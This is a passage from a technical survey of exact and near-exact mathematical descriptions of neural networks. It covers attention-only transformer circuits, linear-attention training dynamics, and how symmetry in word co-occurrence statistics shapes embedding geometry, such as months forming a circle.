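The method requires a trained network, so it describes the gates but doesn't predict them. It also requires each neuron to keep roughly the same pattern throughout training. Both conditions were easy to meet here because the data set had only 24 examples (eight items in three contexts) and the gates stayed fixed from the start. A large network trained on varied data could have an enormous number of distinct patterns. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that a gated network with many pathways would be as hard to interpret as the original.

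The mathematics also gets harder as the number of pathways grows. N pathways can have up to N² tables of input correlations, and the equations separate fully only if all the tables share the same modes, which they generally don't for unstructured data. Gated linear networks extend exact solutions to some nonlinear tasks, but the cases solved so far have few pathways and considerable regularity. Nobody has shown that a network trained on something like ordinary text would have either.

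## Attention-only transformers: what can be written out exactly

Gated linear networks can be solved because researchers set the gates in advance. Attention heads in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are similar in one respect. Each head mixes information from different words of a text, and once we know the proportions of the mixture, the rest of the head's computation is linear. But the transformer computes those proportions from the text, so they are not set in advance.

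Most transformers alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are weight layers with a simple nonlinear function applied to each neuron. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied small language models without MLPs, called attention-only transformers. They derived a formula for the output in terms of the weights and the attention proportions. The derivation does not depend on the training data.

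### What an attention head does

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream. The list starts as the token's embedding, a column of a learned matrix W_E. Each layer adds its output to the list, and at the end a matrix W_U converts the list into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more probability the model gives it of coming next.

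Write xᵢ for the list at position i. An attention head updates it in three steps:

- It scores every position j up to and including i: sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ.
- It turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1: Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ). This step is the softmax, and the table A of all the proportions is the head's attention pattern.
- It adds the mixture Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ to the list at position i.

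The head has four weight matrices, but they occur only in two products. The QK circuit, W_QᵀW_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, W_OW_V, determines what it copies from there. (The models also feed each token's position into the scores, which adds terms to the QK circuit.)

### One layer as a set of tables

In a one-layer model, the heads read the embeddings directly. Write tⱼ for a list with a 1 in the place of the token at position j and 0 everywhere else, so that xⱼ = W_E tⱼ. The scores for the token after position i are then

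W_U W_E tᵢ + (sum over heads and positions j of) Aᵢⱼ (W_U W_O W_V W_E) tⱼ.

Elhage and colleagues call this a path expansion because each term follows one route from an input token to the output. The first term skips the heads, and each of the others goes through one head. The weights along each path multiply out to a table with one row and one column per token. Each head also has a second table, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, which gives the attention score between any two tokens.

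The table for the direct path can only describe adjacent tokens, such as "Obama" often following "Barack". A head's two tables together describe skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, raise the score of C". In the models that Elhage and colleagues examined, most heads used these rules largely for copying, which made earlier tokens more likely to appear again.

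The tables also expose a kind of mistake that would be puzzling from the model's behavior alone. Suppose a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The QK table must then direct attention from both "in" and "at" back to "keep". The OV table's effect depends only on the attended token, so "keep" raises "mind" and "bay" in both cases. The head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

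A one-layer model has an exact description in terms of tokens, with no assumption about symmetry, but the description is far larger than the model. A model with 12 heads, 768 numbers per position and a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 79 million weights. Its 25 tables have 2.5 billion entries each, or nearly 800 times as many numbers in total. Elhage and colleagues compare this kind of understanding to knowing what it means to query a large database, where the algorithm is clear but nobody can hold all the contents in their head.

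### Two layers and the induction head

With a second layer, heads can use what earlier heads have written. Let H₁ stand for everything a first-layer head does to the lists, that is, mixing them with its attention pattern and multiplying by its OV circuit, and let H₂ stand for the same in the second layer. Each layer adds its result to what was already there, so together they apply

(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁) = 1 + H₁ + H₂ + H₂H₁.

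The last term goes through both heads and acts like an additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. With 12 heads per layer, each bracket has 13 terms and the product has 169. One is the direct path, 24 go through a single head, and 144 are virtual heads.

The attention scores in the second layer expand in the same way. Each score compares two positions, and the information at each position can take any of 13 paths through the first layer, so every second-layer head has another 169 terms in its QK circuit. One of those terms is enough to produce an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it.

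Take the text "red fox ran red", preceded by a start marker. At each position, a first-layer head attends to the previous position and copies its token into a spare part of the list. At the final "red", a second-layer head compares the current token with these copies. Suppose its QK circuit gives a match a score of 8 and everything else 0.

| Position | Token | Copied in by layer 1 | Score from the last "red" | Attention |
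|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | start marker | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | red | start marker | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | fox | red | 8 | 0.9987 |
| 4 | ran | fox | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | red | ran | 0 | 0.0003 |

Nearly all the attention goes to "fox", and the OV circuit raises the score of the attended token, so the model predicts "fox" even if "red fox" never appeared in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

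This account leaves out most of the 169 paths, so its accuracy depends on how little they contribute. Elhage and colleagues measured the contribution of the virtual heads by running a two-layer model repeatedly with its attention patterns held fixed, which let them limit how many heads any signal could pass through. The virtual heads made only a small difference to the model's error. For the attention scores, their original diagram showed only one first-layer head feeding the induction heads, because a bug in their software had hidden other connections. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected the measurement used to decide which terms of the expansion to keep, not the expansion itself.

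The induction head's rule stays the same if we relabel every token in the vocabulary, which is why we can state it in one sentence. Text itself lacks this symmetry, since "Barack" and "red" are not interchangeable. The path expansion works without symmetry, but the shortest piece of explanation it has produced describes a symmetric rule.

### Where exactness ends

Once the attention patterns are fixed, the outputs are an exactly linear function of the tokens, but the softmax makes each pattern depend on the whole context. In the example, the match received 99.9 per cent of the attention. If the same text were 2,048 tokens long and contained only one match, the same weights would give it 59 per cent, because the other 2,047 positions would each take some of the attention. A statement such as "this head attends to the matching token" is therefore approximate even when every score is known.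 On a small enough task, researchers can bound the error from this approximation, as they have for an attention-only transformer that finds the largest of several numbers.

Layer normalisation causes a milder problem. It centres each layer's input, a list of numbers, and rescales it to a standard size. Everything except one division, by a number that depends on the text, can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Elhage and colleagues treat this number as a variable weight on every path that passes through the layer. The expansion still holds, but paths through different layers become hard to compare.

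Depth is the larger obstacle. With 12 heads per layer, the number of paths is 13 to the power of the number of layers:

| Layers | Paths from input to output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 169 |
| 4 | 28,561 |
| 12 | about 23 trillion |

The last row uses the numbers of layers and heads in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and counts only its attention. Of the paths, 144 go through one head, 9,504 through two and 380,160 through three. If the short paths carried nearly all of the effect, a description could leave out the longer ones. Elhage and colleagues expected the longer paths to matter more in larger models.

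Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, tried to explain a deep model by hand. The task extends induction to a chain of lookups, as in "a = 3, b = a, c = b, what is c?" Muşat proved, under a simplified model of information flow, that a chain of D steps needs at least log₃(2D) layers. One network had 24 single-head attention layers and no MLPs, which gives about 17 million paths. By inspecting its attention patterns on four-step chains, Muşat traced the answer to heads in five of the layers. Muşat then tested this account by removing parts of the network (ablation), which raised the mean squared error from 0.031 to 0.045. The description is therefore near-exact, with a known remainder of almost half the original error.

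Muşat also analyzed three 12-layer transformers trained on chains of three steps. All three began with a head that joins the two tokens of each pair, much like the first half of an induction head. After that, their circuits were very different, so explaining one network didn't explain another trained on the same task.

Most real transformers also have MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the weights. The MLPs' nonlinear functions prevent the multiplying out that works for attention, although some researchers have designed replacement layers that allow it.

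### Attention without the softmax

If the softmax is the main source of inexactness, one option is to remove it. Linear attention uses the raw scores sᵢⱼ as the proportions, so a head outputs Σⱼ sᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ. The scores contain products of the inputs, so despite the name this isn't a linear function of the text.

Researchers mostly study linear attention on in-context regression. Each sequence contains example pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), followed by a new x whose y the model has to predict. Within a sequence, every y equals w · x for the same hidden vector w. Because w changes from one sequence to the next, the model can't memorise it and has to work it out from the examples.

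Early work on this task read a learning algorithm out of the weights. If the score between an example and the query is their dot product, and the OV circuit passes on η times the example's y, the layer predicts

η Σ yₙ (xₙ · x_query).

A linear model that starts with zero weights and takes one gradient descent step of size η on the examples makes the same prediction. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, both calculations give 30η, which is the right answer, 6, when η = 0.2. With the pairs (1, 2) and (1, 2), the same η gives 2.4 instead of 6, so a step size built into the transformer's weights can only work well for typical sequences.

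*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reported that training a single linear attention layer produces weights that approximately match this construction. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that a one-layer model at the global minimum of the loss carries out one step of gradient descent. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) extended the construction to models that predict the next element of a sequence. The extended version uses weight matrices made up of zeros, identity matrices, η and an initial guess, and it requires each token to contain both the current element and the previous one. Ordinary input doesn't have this format, but the first layers of trained transformers turned out to create it, much as the first half of an induction head does.

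Those results concern the finished network. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, described the path that training takes. They assumed that each x has D numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance Λ, that w comes from a standard Gaussian, and that the weights start out small, with those irrelevant to the task at zero. In their simpler model, each head has one matrix U in place of separate query and key matrices, and the prediction is

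Σ over heads of v βᵀU x_query, with β = (1/N) Σ yₙxₙ.

This is linear in the D² products of an entry of β and an entry of the query. The model is therefore exactly a two-layer linear network that receives those products as inputs, and the theory of deep linear networks applies to it. With a single output there is only one mode to learn, so the error stays flat for a while and then drops once. When Λ is the identity matrix, the prediction at time t is σ(t) βᵀx_query, where

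σ(t) = E / [(1 + (1 + D)/N)(E − 1) + √D/w₀²], with E = exp(2√D t/τ)

and w₀ is the initial size of a layer's weights. This is another S-curve. For D = 4 and N = 31 it levels off at 0.86 rather than 1, because 31 examples give only a noisy estimate of the correlations and it pays to shrink the prediction a little.

Real transformers keep the query and key matrices separate, and that changes the path. With one query vector and one key vector per head, the heads pick up the modes of Λ one at a time, from the largest variance to the smallest. Zhang and colleagues found 2^D combinations of modes at which training could pause, of which it visits only D + 1. While a head learns a mode of variance λ, its weights follow a single equation, which for long contexts is

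τ dv/dt = λ²v² − λ³v⁵.

The equation has no general closed-form solution for v(t), so it has to be solved numerically. It is also approximate, because it assumes that the other heads don't change in the meantime. For a simulation with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and 31 examples per sequence, the theory predicts error plateaus at 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 and a final error of 0.14, and the simulated curves matched these levels well. The time to learn a mode grows as 1/λ², so from equally small starting weights the weakest mode takes about 16 times as long as the strongest. At each plateau the network performs principal component regression, which is regression using only the modes learned so far.

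The closed form for σ(t) uses a symmetry, because data with identity covariance look the same after any rotation. For other covariances, Zhang and colleagues need the modes of Λ, so their results are exact or near-exact up to that decomposition. These results still use a weaker symmetry, which is that a Gaussian distribution doesn't change if we reverse its sign along any one mode. The training equations contain both Λ and the average square of the covariance measured within a sequence, and the two matrices share their modes because of this symmetry. Real data may not have it, and if the matrices didn't share their modes, the equations would again mix the modes.

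The path also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analysed the same model under spectral gradient flow, an idealised version of a newer training method called Muon, and found that all the heads learn at the same time and rate. When Zhang and colleagues restored the softmax, they again saw one drop in the error with merged matrices and several with separate ones, which supports the overall pattern but not the formulas.

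### A task solved by hand and by training

Another test of exact understanding is to work out the weights by hand and compare them with those that training finds. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) did this for unscrambling a list in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*. The network receives instructions followed by scrambled items. For example, the instructions 2, 3, 1 and the items b, c, a mean that b belongs in second place, c in third and a in first.

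Their hand-built solution has two attention layers with a softmax and no MLPs. The first layer copies each item's instruction to that item, so b is paired with 2, c with 3 and a with 1. In the second layer, each of the first three positions attends to the item paired with that position's number and copies it, which gives a, b, c. The weight matrices contain only zeros and identity blocks, multiplied by a large constant. Because of the softmax, the copying is exact only in the limit as that constant goes to infinity.

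A network trained on lists of ten items reached a mean squared error of about 0.00015, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Its weights were almost as simple as the hand-built ones, but different. In its first layer, the instructions fetch the items, and its second layer passes them to the output. Both solutions are valid, so we can't tell which one a network has learned just from knowing one exact solution to the task.

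Both also require early positions to read from later ones. The causal mask in language models prevents this by restricting each position to itself and earlier ones. Alur and colleagues proved that with the mask, no attention-only transformer of this kind, however deep, can undo any permutation except the trivial one. The masked network they trained did no better than guessing. Adding blank positions at the end of the input makes a solution possible again, since those positions come after all the items.

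This case is weaker evidence about symmetry than the path expansion, because the task treats all positions in the list alike, and the identity blocks in the weights reflect that. Like modular addition, it is a symmetric task with a short closed form.

### Pretrained models

When applied to a language model trained on ordinary text, these methods can give either a description of the first layer that holds for every text or a description of all the layers that holds for one text at a time.

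Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, took the first course with the smallest GPT-2. In that model the input to the first attention layer is a token embedding e plus a position embedding p, divided by a number σ from layer normalisation. The attention score from position i to position j is then

(eᵢ + pᵢ) W_QK (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ / σᵢσⱼ + b (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ / σⱼ,

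where b comes from constants that the model adds to its queries. Multiplying this out gives six terms, each involving only tokens, only positions or one of each. The split is exact and includes the normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues had set aside.

Kamoda and colleagues used it to study how the model reassembles words that its tokeniser splits. For the fragment "iens", the token term of head 7 gives its highest scores, out of 50,257 tokens, to " sap" and "Al", the beginnings of "sapiens" and "Aliens". To check this more widely, they compared each head's ranking with the pairs of adjacent tokens in a large collection of web text, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Head 7 averaged 0.88 and two others came close to 0.8, while four of the twelve heads scored below 0.5. Some heads do other things; head 1, for instance, gives its highest scores to tokens identical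 to the current one.

The position terms sum to a steadily rising line plus a wave, which together favour nearby tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues ran the model on real text, the attention of head 7 at position 500 followed the pattern calculated from these terms. Head 1 mostly attended to the current token, because its token term outweighs the position terms. Predicting each head's behaviour from the weights therefore required working out which of the six terms dominates in that head.

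The method is hard to extend to later layers or newer models. From the second layer on, the input also contains the output of an MLP, so it no longer splits into a token part and a position part. Many newer models handle position differently and have no biases, which removes some terms from the decomposition. Even within the first layer, Kamoda and colleagues could not explain how the model avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are already complete words.

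*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) instead freezes everything in the model that depends on the text. It holds the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed, and replaces each nonlinear function φ(z) in an MLP with multiplication by the number φ(z)/z. The whole transformer, including its MLPs, then becomes one linear operator that reproduces the model's output exactly.

The operator is exact only for the text it came from. For example, if a neuron squares its input, the multiplier frozen at z = 3 is 3, which correctly gives 9, but at z = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16. The tangent line at z = 3 would give 15, which is closer. Atad and colleagues prove a bound on the error for a changed input, but the bound includes the full change in the network's own output, so it guarantees little. The operator is also far larger than the network it describes. For a 128-token text in BERT-Base,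 a language model with about 110 million weights, it has 9.7 billion entries, nearly 90 times the number of weights.

The operator is useful in practice for the summaries that can be derived from it. Atad and colleagues reduced it to one relevance score per pair of tokens, then hid the most relevant tokens and measured how much the model's final internal representation changed. On BERT-Base, their best version scored 0.158, while all earlier ways of combining attention patterns scored below 0.09. On models that generate text, such as Pythia-1B, it ranked first or second, but without a clear lead.

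Atad and colleagues also tested whether one operator works for several texts. For relations such as a profession and its usual workplace, they averaged the operators from three examples and applied the result to new cases in Pythia-1B. On most relations, the average predicted the model's answers more often than an earlier linear method designed for the purpose. On some, including the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods did little better than random guessing. They attribute this to the limits of describing the model with linear maps alone.

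## Approximate symmetry in the statistics of language

Text as a whole has nothing like the symmetry of modular addition, but some groups of words might have it approximately. This matters because the argument from symmetry depends on real tasks, such as predicting text, having no symmetry to exploit. Word embeddings are a good place to check, because the simplest embedding models learn only from how often words occur near each other. Researchers can therefore calculate from those counts what a model will learn.

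### Word embeddings, solved without symmetry

The best-known of these models is word2vec. It goes through a text and adjusts the embeddings w so that the product wᵢ · wⱼ grows for words i and j that occur near each other and shrinks for random pairs. The trained embeddings allow a kind of arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the logarithms in word2vec's loss with the first few terms of their Taylor series and solved the simplified model. Write z for wᵢ · wⱼ, Pᵢⱼ for the probability that the two words occur together, and PᵢPⱼ for what that probability would be if they were independent. Each pair then contributes

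Pᵢⱼ(z²/4 − z) + PᵢPⱼ(z²/4 + z)

to the loss. This is a parabola in z, and its lowest point is at

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The table M* is the normalised co-occurrence matrix. Its entry for a pair of words is 0 if they occur independently, 1 if they occur together three times as often as chance predicts, and −2 if they never occur together.

With 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word, the embeddings can't match every entry. If every pair has equal weight in the loss, the best compromise keeps the 200 strongest modes of M*:

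Wᵢₘ = Φᵢₘ √λₘ

Here Φᵢₘ is the entry for word i in the pattern of mode m, and λₘ is the strength of that mode. Each mode has the same input and output pattern because M* is symmetric. Rotating all the embeddings together gives an equally good solution, because it leaves their products unchanged. The equal weights matter because, with arbitrary weights, finding the best embeddings belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient solution.

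When training starts from very small random weights, the model learns the strongest modes first, along the same S-curves as deep linear networks. The argument for random starting weights drops some small terms without a full proof that they stay small. None of this requires symmetry in the text. The solution is exact up to a decomposition and describes a model that learns from ordinary language.

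After training on two billion words of Wikipedia, the simplified model completed 65.1 per cent of the analogies in a standard test, close to word2vec's 68.0 per cent. Decomposing M* directly, which took about ten minutes on one graphics card, gave 66.3 per cent. Decomposing log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), the target used in earlier theory, gave only 8.4 per cent. This logarithm goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together, so rare pairs dominate the fit. The three strongest modes corresponded to biography, government and geography, but modes around the hundredth had no recognisable topic.

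This result contradicts the first premise of the argument from symmetry, that the known closed forms come from group symmetry in the task. The formula explains where the embeddings come from, but a defender of the argument could still object that it isn't shorter than they are. For 10,000 words, M* has 50 million distinct entries, while the embeddings have two million. To shorten the formula, researchers need a formula for the modes, which symmetry provides.

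### Months on a circle

Earlier work had found that language models place the months on a circle in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues traced the circle to M* in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). They observed that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on the interval between them. By this measure, January and February are about as strongly associated as November and December. The part of M* that covers the months therefore has the form c(i − j), as in modular addition, and its modes are Fourier waves.

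Let x be a month's position in a year that runs from −1 to 1. Its embedding is then proportional to

(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …).

The first two numbers place the months on a circle. The next two place them on a second circle, which the months go around twice a year. Adding one of these two numbers as a third coordinate bends the first circle into a saddle shape that researchers call a Pringle.

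Symmetry fixes the waves but not the radii aₙ, which depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. In Wikipedia the fall is close to exponential, exp(−distance/σ), summed over neighbouring years because "January" near "April" can refer to the January before or after. For many evenly spaced words this gives

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

so a single number, σ, sets all the radii. If σ is 0.5, or three months, the second circle has 0.56 times the radius of the first and the third has 0.39 times. The slowest wave is always the largest, which is why a two-dimensional plot of the months shows a plain circle.

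Karkada and colleagues compared these curves with embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with the internal representations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Both matched the predicted shape, with some exceptions. The word "may" is usually a verb, so its embedding sits off the circle, and they left it out when finding the circle's axes. In Gemma, the prompt "The month of the year is May" removed most of the distortion. The theory assumes that M* has no modes of negative strength, but about half of those in the real table are negative. As a result, it usually gets the overall size of the embeddings wrong, although it predicts the relative radii well.

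### Timelines and maps

Historical years also lie along a line, but 1700 and 2020 aren't neighbours. Shifting every year forward by one pushes the last year off the end, so the shifts don't form a group that acts on the list. If co-occurrence still depends only on the interval, the modes are waves that no longer complete a whole number of cycles. For an exponential fall, the first wave is sin kx with

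k = π − arctan(σk).

This equation has no solution in standard functions, but a computer can solve it immediately. For σ = 0.5, the solution is k = 2.29, so the wave completes 0.73 of a cycle over the whole timeline. The next wave completes 1.11 cycles. Plotting these two waves against each other gives an open curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it. The formula for the radii is the same, with k in place of πn.

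The embeddings of years followed these curves, with kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia articles mention unusually often. Gemma's representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 also resemble one another, because it processes years digit by digit.

Researchers had already observed in large models that a linear formula can recover a year from its embedding. The theory also explains this result, because a sum of slow waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues proved that the squared error with r waves shrinks roughly as 1/r on a timeline and 1/√r on a map.

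The 48 contiguous American states are not evenly spaced, so no formula gives their modes. Karkada and colleagues instead computed the modes numerically from a table that depends only on the distance between states. The strongest modes vary slowly across the map, as do those in the embeddings and in Gemma. The agreement is only qualitative, and they set the two parameters of the distance rule by eye.

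### Why the circle survives deletion

The months still formed a circle in the right order when Karkada and colleagues removed the information about how often months occur together. They did this by editing M* directly, without deleting any sentences. They set every month-to-month entry to zero, as if any two months occurred together only as often as chance predicts. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and embeddings of 1,000 numbers each, the products of the months' embeddings were close to the original values of those entries.

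The information survives in the other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In the paper's model, every seasonal word i has a time of year tᵢ when it is most common, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words appear independently once the time of year is given, the co-occurrence of any two depends only on the gap between their peaks. The time of year is a latent variable, one that never appears in the table but shapes many of its entries.

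The definition of a mode explains why deletion then does so little. The entry for word i in a mode is a weighted sum over all the words it occurs with:

Φᵢₘ = (1/λₘ) × (sum over words j of) M*ᵢⱼ Φⱼₘ.

Suppose there are 1,200 seasonal words spread evenly over the year. The months are 12 of the 1,200 terms in the sum, so deleting them changes a month's position by about 1 per cent. Karkada and colleagues proved that, for a fixed embedding size, the effect vanishes as the number of seasonal words grows.

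In practice, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the 12 months in the right order, in a table that contained only those words and the months and still had the month-to-month entries set to zero. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead did not recover the order, because they have no season. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar result for analogies, in which "king" and "queen" keep their relation to "man" and "woman" even when all the word pairs involved are missing from the text. In its model, each word has several yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and those attributes also affect many other words.

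Cyclic statistics produce a circle in some networks but not others. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, independently found cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia, and a circle in autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. They also trained ReLU autoencoders on 12 artificial features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six hidden neurons the features formed a circle, and with six to ten they formed opposite pairs. With 12, each feature had its own direction and the circle was gone. In word2vec-like models the circle doesn't depend on a shortage of dimensions, because training fits the products of the embeddings to M* itself. Predicting geometry from symmetry therefore also requires knowing what the network is trained to minimise.

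### Measuring the fit for months, chords and stars

Most of these comparisons rely on plots, but *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) measures the fit numerically and extends the theory to other groups. In its theorem for finite groups, each word corresponds to exactly one element of a group. If M* stays the same when any group element acts on all the words at once, the embeddings consist of entries of the group's irreps. A second version of the theorem covers continuous groups, such as the rotations of a sphere.

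They checked the symmetry by averaging each set of entries in M* that should be equal and measuring how much of the variation in M* these averages explain. Then they compared each word's predicted position with its actual one using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

| Words | Source | Variation explained | Cosine | Cosine with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
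| 12 months | 17 million words of Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 24 chords | 371 Bach chorales | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 39 stars and constellations | four star guides | – | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 188 stars and constellations | activations of Mistral Large 2 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

For the months, seven averages replace the 78 distinct entries of the table. This description is near-exact, with a stated error, but it covers only 12 words. It also required separating the month "may" from the verb. Before Storan and colleagues did this, the cosine was 0.90. Under exact symmetry, the modes would come in pairs of equal strength, but the measured strengths were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second.

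The chords provide a test of a non-Abelian symmetry group. The 12 major and 12 minor chords are related by transposition, which moves every note by the same interval, and inversion, which turns major chords into minor ones and back. Together these operations form a group of 24 elements. Imposing the full symmetry reduces the table from 300 distinct entries to 19. Imposing transposition alone leaves 26 entries and explains 0.83 of the variation, and requiring inversion as well lowers that share very little. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

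The cosine of 0.98 applies to the strongest pair of modes, and it drops to 0.94 and 0.80 for the next two pairs. The first pair reproduces the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to show how closely keys are related. The symmetric description also needs less data. When fitted to 12 chorales, it predicted the embeddings from unseen chorales with a cosine of 0.89, while the full table needed about 50 chorales to do as well. But when fitted to half the collection, the full table did slightly better, so the part that the symmetry leaves out seems to contain some real pattern.

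The analysis of stars builds on Berdnikov and Liokumovich's finding that large language models represent celestial objects on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. The three that vary most slowly give the objects' positions on the sphere, and the next five add finer patterns. Five of seven language models showed harmonics in roughly this order. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the sphere is clear even though the angles explain only about half of the variation in similarity between objects.

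The evidence from text is much weaker. Storan and colleagues started with 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which objects close together in the sky also tended to occur together. General Wikipedia text did not show this tendency. Their simulations suggest that the cosine of 0.55 could be low just because they had little text, about 131,000 words. The result shows that embeddings from such books take roughly the predicted shape. It can't show that writing about stars usually has this symmetry, because they chose the books for nearly the same relation that the theory assumes.

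### Trees of categories

Many words belong to nested categories rather than to cycles or maps. Owls are birds, birds are animals, and animals are organisms. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) studied trees of such categories in WordNet, a database of relations between words, and found that the average co-occurrence between words falls roughly exponentially with their distance along the tree.

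If only distance matters, swapping the two branches below any point leaves M* unchanged, much as swapping the canary with the salmon did in the deep linear network example. These swaps can't turn "organism" into "owl", so the words don't correspond to the elements of a group and the symmetry determines less. For a tree with 15 words in four levels, the symmetry splits the 15-by-15 table into blocks of sizes 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Finding the modes inside the larger blocks still takes a calculation.

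Nava and Wyart proved that the first mode varies only with depth in the tree and that the leading splits after it run from coarse to fine. For organisms, the first split separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and trees from flowers. They confirmed this order in word2vec embeddings and in the output weights of Gemma 2B. The rule holds for averages, but individual pairs of words scatter around it. They restricted the test to nouns without competing meanings among the words studied, and their main measurements used trees in which every branch divides in two.

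### From geometry to computation

Even for months, the symmetry holds for the co-occurrence statistics but not for the task of predicting text. Replacing every month with the next one barely changes the months' co-occurrence table, but it turns "Christmas is in December" into "Christmas is in January". A model that had only the symmetry could not distinguish the true sentence from the false one.

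Finding a circular representation also doesn't show how the model uses it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked what month comes six months after August and found that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for ordinary numbers, and then converts 14 to February. A model with a circle of months could instead rotate August by six steps, as in modular addition with p = 12.

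They showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. When they copied the state for "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Across many such tests, it gave the predicted sum, sometimes plus 100, over 60 per cent of the time, and it never answered with a month. The sum was present by layer 18, but a circle for the answer appeared at that position only in layers 22 to 25.

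The addition relies on 28 neurons in layer 18, which use Fourier waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. These periods come from decimal numbers rather than the calendar, so inferring the algorithm from the circle of months would give the wrong algorithm.

The points between the words on a circle may not mean anything either. The theory predicts seven positions for the days of the week, and researchers draw the ring through them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the representation of a day along this ring in equal steps, again in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's later behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states.

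The ring does not seem to be a continuous scale of time, with late Monday partway towards Tuesday. Naming an hour shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Moving the representation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

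The step from embeddings to language models also rests mostly on empirical evidence. The proofs cover models that learn from pairs of words, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out that they explain a static geometry. They do not explain how a transformer's layers change that geometry.

### How much of a vocabulary could symmetry cover?

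A rough count suggests that cycles, timelines and maps cover little of a language. The 12 months, the 321 years from 1700 to 2020 and the 48 states total 381 entries, or about 1.5 per cent of the 25,000-word vocabulary that Karkada and colleagues used. In the Wikipedia sample that Storan and colleagues analysed, each month occurs roughly 3,000 times in 17 million words, so the twelve months make up about 0.2 per cent of the text. Days, colours, ages and numbers would raise these figures somewhat. Categories could cover many more words, since WordNet includes most common nouns, but their symmetry is weaker and the fit is looser. Storan and colleagues expect many word families to have no such symmetry.

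Counting words can understate the role of symmetry, because a latent variable such as the time of year also affects "ski" and "hurricane", which belong to no cycle of words. Counting can also overstate that role, because the seasonal waves take up only a few of the hundreds of numbers in each embedding. A better measure would be the share of variation in all of M* that the symmetric patterns explain together. The published figures cover one family at a time, and the months make up 78 of the roughly 312 million distinct entries in the table for 25,000 words.

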